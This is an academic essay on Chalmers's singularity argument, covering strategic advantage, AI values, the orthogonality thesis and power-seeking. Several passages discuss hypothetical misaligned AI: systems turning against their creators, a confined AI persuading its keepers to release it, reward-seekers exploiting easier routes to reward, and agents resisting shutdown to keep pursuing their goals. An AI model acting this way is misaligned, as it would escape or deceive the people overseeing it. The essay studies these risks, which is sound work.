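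Finally, Chalmers gives no argument that a single system will prevail. Grace notes that AI could be worth more than all other human efforts combined and still have no strategic advantage, because different people or organisations might control different copies. In 2009, Bostrom had left open whether the transition to superintelligence would be "abrupt and singular" or more gradual, with several centres of power. Chalmers also leaves this open, and his introduction mentions an arms race between warring machines as one danger.

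A system could do terrible harm without dominating anyone. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Kaj Sotala (2018) therefore proposed the weaker notion of a "major strategic advantage", which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. Sotala notes that an AI system might turn against its creators just to gain more independence, or to defend itself against takeover attempts by stronger AI systems.

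Several of Chalmers's warnings require only this weaker kind of advantage. For example, he describes a "singularity bomb", an AI+ designed to value the destruction of the planet above everything else. Its second aim is to create ever more intelligent systems with the same values until one succeeds. Such a system would need the power to destroy the world but not to rule it. The second aim also suggests that Chalmers did not expect every AI+ to be able to destroy the world from the start.

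### How much power Chalmers was committed to

One can still make a good case that Chalmers believed a superintelligence would have overwhelming power, even though he left this out of his premises. He gives four options for people's place in a world with AI+ or AI++: extinction, isolation, inferiority, and integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves. None of them has ordinary humans remaining in charge of a world they share with superintelligent systems. He expects a disaster, by human standards, if a powerful AI+ or AI++ ever has the wrong values. He also thinks people would almost certainly fail to confine a superintelligence that wanted to get out.

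His advice about designing early AI systems supports the same reading. He recommends taking great care over their values because those values may be passed on to an AI++. This would matter much less if people could overrule an AI++ whose values they disliked. Together with the 2012 remark about AI+, these passages are too consistent to dismiss as loose wording.

The case against starts with the conditions Chalmers attaches to his claims. He predicts disaster from a "powerful" AI+ or AI++, and he wouldn't need that adjective if every such system were powerful by definition. He also makes most of the claims while recommending precautions, which are sensible even against a danger one considers merely possible. He never uses the claims to support a premise, so he could withdraw all of them without changing the argument for an intelligence explosion.

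Chalmers didn't argue for overwhelming power, but these points don't show that he doubted it. The list of four options, in particular, has no such condition attached. On the fairest reading, he expected superintelligent systems, taken together, to be far more powerful than unenhanced humans. He did not commit himself to the view that any one of them would be more powerful than all the others combined, and his remarks about AI+ systems controlling one another suggest that he took seriously the possibility that none would be. A decisive strategic advantage requires power over rivals as well as over humans, so someone could accept everything Chalmers wrote about power and still expect that no system will ever have one.

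## What the argument leaves open about how that power would be used

Chalmers says nothing in his numbered premises about what a superintelligence would want. Motivation enters the argument only through the condition "absent defeaters", and only as motivation to build more intelligent systems. If a series of AI systems ends in an AI++, every system before the last must have wanted to build its successor enough to do it, but we learn very little about why. One system might value scientific progress, another might be following its owners' orders, and a third might want an ally in a war. The last system need not want to build anything.

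Chalmers's principle about capacities implies that an AI++ able to take over the world would still need a motive and an opportunity to do so, although he uses the principle only to define defeaters. The same applies to the benefits people hope for, such as the cure for all known diseases and the end to poverty that Chalmers mentions. A system able to cure every disease would do so only if it wanted to, or wanted to obey someone who wanted the diseases cured, and only if it could get laboratories and patients.

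Chalmers's practical advice covers both missing conditions, with internal constraints on a system's makeup, above all its values, and external constraints on its dealings with people. The main external constraint is to build and study early systems in a virtual world, a simulated environment inside a computer. Chalmers calls the ideal version a "leakproof singularity", in which nothing inside can affect the outside. He concludes that this is impossible, or at least pointless, because a system is of no use to people who can't observe it, and observing it lets information out. A system that could talk to its keepers might try to persuade them to release it by describing the lives it would save. Chalmers still recommends virtual worlds for early AI and AI+, but he doesn't expect them to hold an AI++ that wants to leave. If he is right, people can't keep an AI++'s circumstances unfavourable for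 long, so its values matter most.

### Where an AI system's values would come from

Chalmers uses "values" for goals, desires and preferences of every kind. He admits that attributing them to machines may be anthropomorphic, and that an AI++ could be too foreign for the description to be useful. Developers might try to avoid the problem by building systems that answer questions or carry out tasks but have no goals of their own. Chalmers thinks such systems could be a useful first step, but he doubts that the world would stop there, because someone will eventually build AI with capacities like ours, if only by emulating a brain.

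If the first AI+ systems are emulated or enhanced humans, they will probably begin with the basic values of the people they came from, but their other values may drift. An emulation that wants to survive, as its original did, may come to care more about emulations than about biological people. Chalmers thinks the risks may be smaller on this route, since we at least understand the faults of human values well. That understanding may not protect us much, though, because nobody knows how even a decent person would behave with far more power than any ruler has had.

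For other kinds of AI, designers would have to choose the system's values. Chalmers suggests that these should include human survival and well-being, obedience to human commands, and much else that people value, such as peace and justice. Designers could make a system want people's values to be fulfilled, but an AI++ with that goal might fulfil them by changing them, for instance by making everyone content with very little. Designers could instead make the system value the same things people do, but an AI++ might then compete with people for those things.

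How designers could instil these values depends on how they build the system. If they program an AI to follow decision theory, they can set its values by writing its utility function, the rule that assigns a number to each possible outcome. With machine learning or artificial evolution, they control only the starting point, the algorithm and the process, so they have to reward or select the kinds of action they want. Chalmers finds evolution particularly worrying, because systems that evolved by reproducing successfully are unlikely to defer to another species.

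Developers have mostly used machine learning, so they have only this indirect kind of control. As Chalmers says, rewarding helpful actions produces a system that tends to act helpfully, but one such system might care about the people it helps while another cares only about the reward. The two might behave identically until the second found an easier way to get the reward.

Good values also have to last until AI++. Chalmers suggests that in a crisis, an AI might have to create a powerful successor immediately to save the world, with no time to get the successor's values right. Mistakes could also occur even if every system tried to pass its values on intact. If each of the 48 handovers in a series with 10% gains had an independent 1% chance of losing a particular value, that value would have about a 62% chance of surviving them all. At 2%, that chance falls to about 38%. A later system could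 repair an earlier mistake, but it would need some reason to restore the lost value.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and others have proposed a stricter standard of building a system only if its designers can prove that it, and everything it goes on to create, will keep certain benign values. Chalmers regards this as an ideal to aim for, but thinks it optimistic to expect the first AI or AI++ to come about that way.

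### Why indifference could be enough

A powerful AI+ could be dangerous without being hostile to humans. Chalmers argues that if it is merely neutral about some of our values, we can't expect the world to conform to those values in the long run. For example, if it values scientific progress but is neutral about human existence, we can't expect humans to survive. Even a system that values human existence only as one example of conscious or intelligent life may not protect people, since it might fill the world with other minds instead.

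Chalmers doesn't explain why neutrality leads to disaster, but a later passage about robots suggests a reason: humans and AI may compete for space and energy. Neutrality is then fatal if the system wants what people need and can take it. People are neutral about most insects and have left many alone, but have destroyed others by ploughing up their habitat. The words "in the long run" matter because the longer a powerful system keeps expanding its activities, the more likely it is to want something that people depend on.

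A good outcome therefore seems to require developers not only to avoid malicious goals but also to give the system a concern for people in particular, strong enough to outweigh its other interests when these conflict.

### Hume, Kant and a morality explosion

So far, Chalmers has mostly assumed that a system can be as intelligent as one likes and have any values whatever. He associates this view with David Hume, for whom reason can work out how to get what one wants but can't dictate what to want. Immanuel Kant held that some values are more rational than others, and that a fully rational being would be fully moral. If Kant was right, intelligence might improve a system's values, and one could argue as follows:

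1. More intelligent systems are more rational.
2. More rational systems are more moral.
3. So an intelligence explosion brings a "morality explosion" with it.
4. The resulting AI++ systems will be "supermoral", and presumably benign.

Chalmers notes several ways the inference from greater intelligence to greater morality could fail. A system might become more intelligent without becoming more rational. Kant may have meant a special sort of rationality that includes morality, which need not grow with intelligence. Intelligence might also influence values without making them more moral. Chalmers's behavioural measure of intelligence makes the step from intelligence to rationality even harder to support, because a system could score very highly by writing superb moral philosophy while ignoring it in practice.

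The last step is also doubtful. Elsewhere in the paper, Chalmers writes that there is a case for regarding the replacement of humans by more intelligent beings as objectively good, at least if the value of a life depends on its intelligence and complexity. A supermoral system that accepted this case would not be benign from our point of view. Kant's view would also make it harder for designers to control later generations of systems, since a sufficiently intelligent system might reject its predecessors' values as irrational, including those that protected people.

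Chalmers's sympathies lie "more strongly with the Humean view", but he is not sure. In a footnote, he says that designers can certainly build systems that keep goals separate from reasoning, at least on a limited scale, but that humans may not work this way and it may not be an effective route to AI.

A post on the Oxford University Press blog (Oxford University Press, 2015) makes a similar contrast and finds the Humean side reasonable. People might create superintelligence to make paperclips, fight wars or comfort the lonely, and it would be odd if such different machines all ended up with the same goals. Even if rational agents do converge, the post adds, that applies only to agents with conscious goals, plans and values. A myopic machine might be extremely good at manipulating its surroundings without ever reaching the kind of reflection Kant had in mind. This seems right, and it makes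 the Kantian view less reassuring, because one capable design whose values are independent of its intelligence would be enough to cause trouble, whatever is true of rational agents in general.

### Hanson's alternative to shared values

Robin Hanson doubted that shared values should be the priority. In his commentary for the symposium, *Meet the new conflict, same as the old conflict* (2012), he accepted that more capable and less capable beings would come into conflict, but argued that such conflicts are common between generations, as older people want to keep their position and younger people gradually take over. According to Chalmers, Hanson's remedy is familiar institutions, such as legal contracts under which the old pay the young to preserve certain loyalties.

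Chalmers gives two replies, and both depend on AI+ systems being far more powerful than people. Humans may be unable to offer the systems as much as they could gain by ignoring the bargain. The systems may also have little incentive to respect human law.

The first reply depends partly on the second. When the first AI+ appears, humans will own almost everything on Earth, so they will have plenty to offer as long as the law protects their ownership. Their offer becomes worthless only if AI systems can simply take the goods. It is easier to imagine the law holding in a world with many AI systems, since they would need rules for dealing with one another. They might leave human property alone to avoid weakening their own property rights. But Chalmers had already warned in 2010 that laws AI systems make for themselves may do little for us.

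Chalmers also argues that Hanson can't avoid the question of values. AI systems with motives like ours may want something humans have, and may see a point in legal stability. But if their motives are very different, the way human generations treat each other is not evidence of how AI systems would treat humans. So even if people relied on contracts and courts, they would still have to keep the values of AI systems within a suitable range.

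### Four places for humans

Chalmers judges his four options for people's place in the world from a self-interested standpoint:

| Possibility | What it would involve | Chalmers's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Humans die out | Obviously undesirable |
| Isolation | Humans and AI+ systems have little or no contact, perhaps because one group lives in a virtual world | Unattractive to many, like a society that shuts its eyes to progress elsewhere |
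| Inferiority | Humans share a world with AI systems as their inferiors | Possibly unworkable, because the machines would be so much faster, and a threat to the significance of human lives |
| Integration | Humans become superintelligent through brain enhancement, or through emulation followed by enhancement | Much preferable, although people would probably have to give up their biological brains in the long run |

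What the AI systems want affects all four outcomes. Isolation lasts only if they are willing to leave people the space and energy they need. Chalmers allows that inferiority might be more attractive if the systems valued human happiness above all else, though he would still rather be their peer. Integration might happen because the systems value our enhancement, or because people enhance themselves first and become the AI+ systems.

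Chalmers declines to say whether an intelligence explosion would be good or bad. The answer depends partly on facts about the future that nobody has. It also depends on whether one is asking about subjective value, meaning what is good for oneself and the people one cares about, or objective value, meaning what is good from a neutral standpoint. He is willing to say that ending disease would be good and that destroying all sentient life would be bad. In other cases, the two kinds of value can differ. Replacing humans with machines would plausibly be bad for us, whatever its objective value. Great scientific progress might be objectively good but leave human researchers feeling that their work had become pointless.

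### The orthogonality thesis

The conclusion that a superintelligence would be dangerous needs a further premise about its motives. Nick Bostrom proposed two theses in 2012 that many writers have since used to supply one. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same means useful, including survival, self-improvement and resources. If both are true, a machine that wants only to make paperclips could be superintelligent, and it would have reasons to stop people from switching it off.

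The orthogonality thesis resembles the view that Chalmers attributes to Hume, but Bostrom denied that the thesis depends on Hume's theory of motivation. He used "intelligence" to mean roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning, and a search for effective plans can serve any goal.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the EA Forum, objects that people treat this claim about what is possible in theory as if it showed that hostile AI is likely. Bostrom observed, for example, that an artificial mind need not care about loyalty or reputation as members of a social species do, but it doesn't follow that the minds people actually build won't care. The criticism is fair, because the thesis removes one reason for confidence, that great intelligence guarantees good behaviour, but doesn't show which goals developers will produce. A defender can answer that a possibility is worth worrying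 about when the stakes are this high. That justifies precautions, but it doesn't show that hostile AI is likely.

### Does "intelligence" change its meaning?

A different objection is that the two halves of the case don't fit together. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstructed the standard argument like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
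2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They accept both premises, but with a different sense of "intelligence" in each. In the first premise, it means general intelligence, an all-round ability like that of humans but greater. In the second, it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal. If the meaning changes between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

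Müller and Cannon then try using one meaning of intelligence throughout. If it means general intelligence, the second premise looks doubtful, because humans can reflect on their goals and sometimes revise them for ethical reasons, and a mind that exceeds humans in virtually every respect should be able to do so too. Now suppose it means instrumental intelligence. Programs already play Go far better than any human without endangering anyone, because they consider nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, a Go program would have to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. But a program that can think that broadly would presumably also ask whether winning at Go is worth so much.

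Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that a machine might well question its goal, but would judge any alternative by the goal it already has. If a machine whose goal is to maximise paperclips considers switching to preserving ecosystems, it will compare how many paperclips each goal would lead to. It will usually find that keeping the old goal leads to more. It might switch to save its paperclips if a more powerful AI threatened to destroy them otherwise.

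Häggström also denies that a superintelligence would be missing anything if it never concluded that killing people is bad. For an agent that cares only about Go, "bad" means fewer wins, so he thinks "killing people is bad" is false for that agent. A more intelligent mind should be less likely to accept false claims, whether that one or the claim that the moon is made of green cheese.

This reply works for a machine with one fixed final goal. Häggström concedes that the theory he is defending already assumes such goals are possible, so his argument is partly circular. People don't seem to have a single final goal, and he suggests that they may have none. A machine with several vague and conflicting goals, as people have, would have no settled standard for rejecting a new one. Its values might then change a good deal on reflection, though they wouldn't necessarily improve.

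Häggström accepts one other way out, which he calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order". It requires that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that learning them compels the agent to act accordingly. Philosophers dispute all three. Even if all three hold, people may not be safe. Bostrom considered the possibility that the true morality demands as much pleasure as possible, in which case a superintelligence would have strong moral reasons to turn all available matter, including us, into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently. Häggström is sceptical of the Tall Order but doesn't rule it out, so he thinks it lowers the risk without removing it. He puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at around 10%.

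The charge of ambiguity doesn't weaken the argument for an intelligence explosion, which doesn't use the orthogonality thesis. In the version with G and H, ethical reasoning is another capacity that may or may not grow along with the ability to design AI. Thorstad raises this possibility in a footnote and adds that it would count against the orthogonality thesis only if the systems also had suitable moral motivation. That condition is hard to meet, because a system could become better at working out what people ought to do without caring about doing it.

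### From useful power to the pursuit of power

According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), writers on instrumental convergence tend to move from the claim that power would make an agent more likely to achieve its goals to the claim that the agent will pursue power, which is much harder to establish. Agents have more than one goal, and they don't always pursue one at the expense of the rest. Most people would find an extra million dollars useful for nearly everything they want, but few of them rob banks, and fear of prison is not the only reason. To predict catastrophe, one would have to show that AI systems will care so little about the consequences that they would be willing to disempower humanity completely to gain power.

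Defenders can reply with Chalmers's neutral system. If it doesn't care about people at all, it loses nothing it values by disempowering them, and it doesn't need an unusually strong desire for power to do so. This reply works only for systems that are indifferent to people or whose concern for them is too weak to outweigh the gain. Neither of Bostrom's theses settles whether developers will build such systems, which depends on training and design.

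Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, used decision theory to examine the claim that power is useful for a wide range of final goals. He found at least an element of truth in the claim but thought it might not predict much, because one can't always tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its final goals. For example, running a shipping company could give a system more power than running a research laboratory if its goals require moving goods, but less if they require making discoveries.

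Tarsney concludes that the claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. This makes intuitive sense, since control over everything includes control over both the shipping company and the laboratory. The motive is therefore easier to predict in a system close to a decisive strategic advantage than in ordinary systems. Chalmers's argument gives no particular reason to expect a system in that position.

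Even a confident prediction that a system would seek such power leaves open what it would do afterwards. A machine that cared most about human welfare might also want near-absolute power, so that nobody could harm the people it was protecting. The designers of Ben Goertzel's AI Nanny would intend it to use its robots on humanity's behalf, but a paperclip maximiser in the same position could use the same robots to make paperclips.
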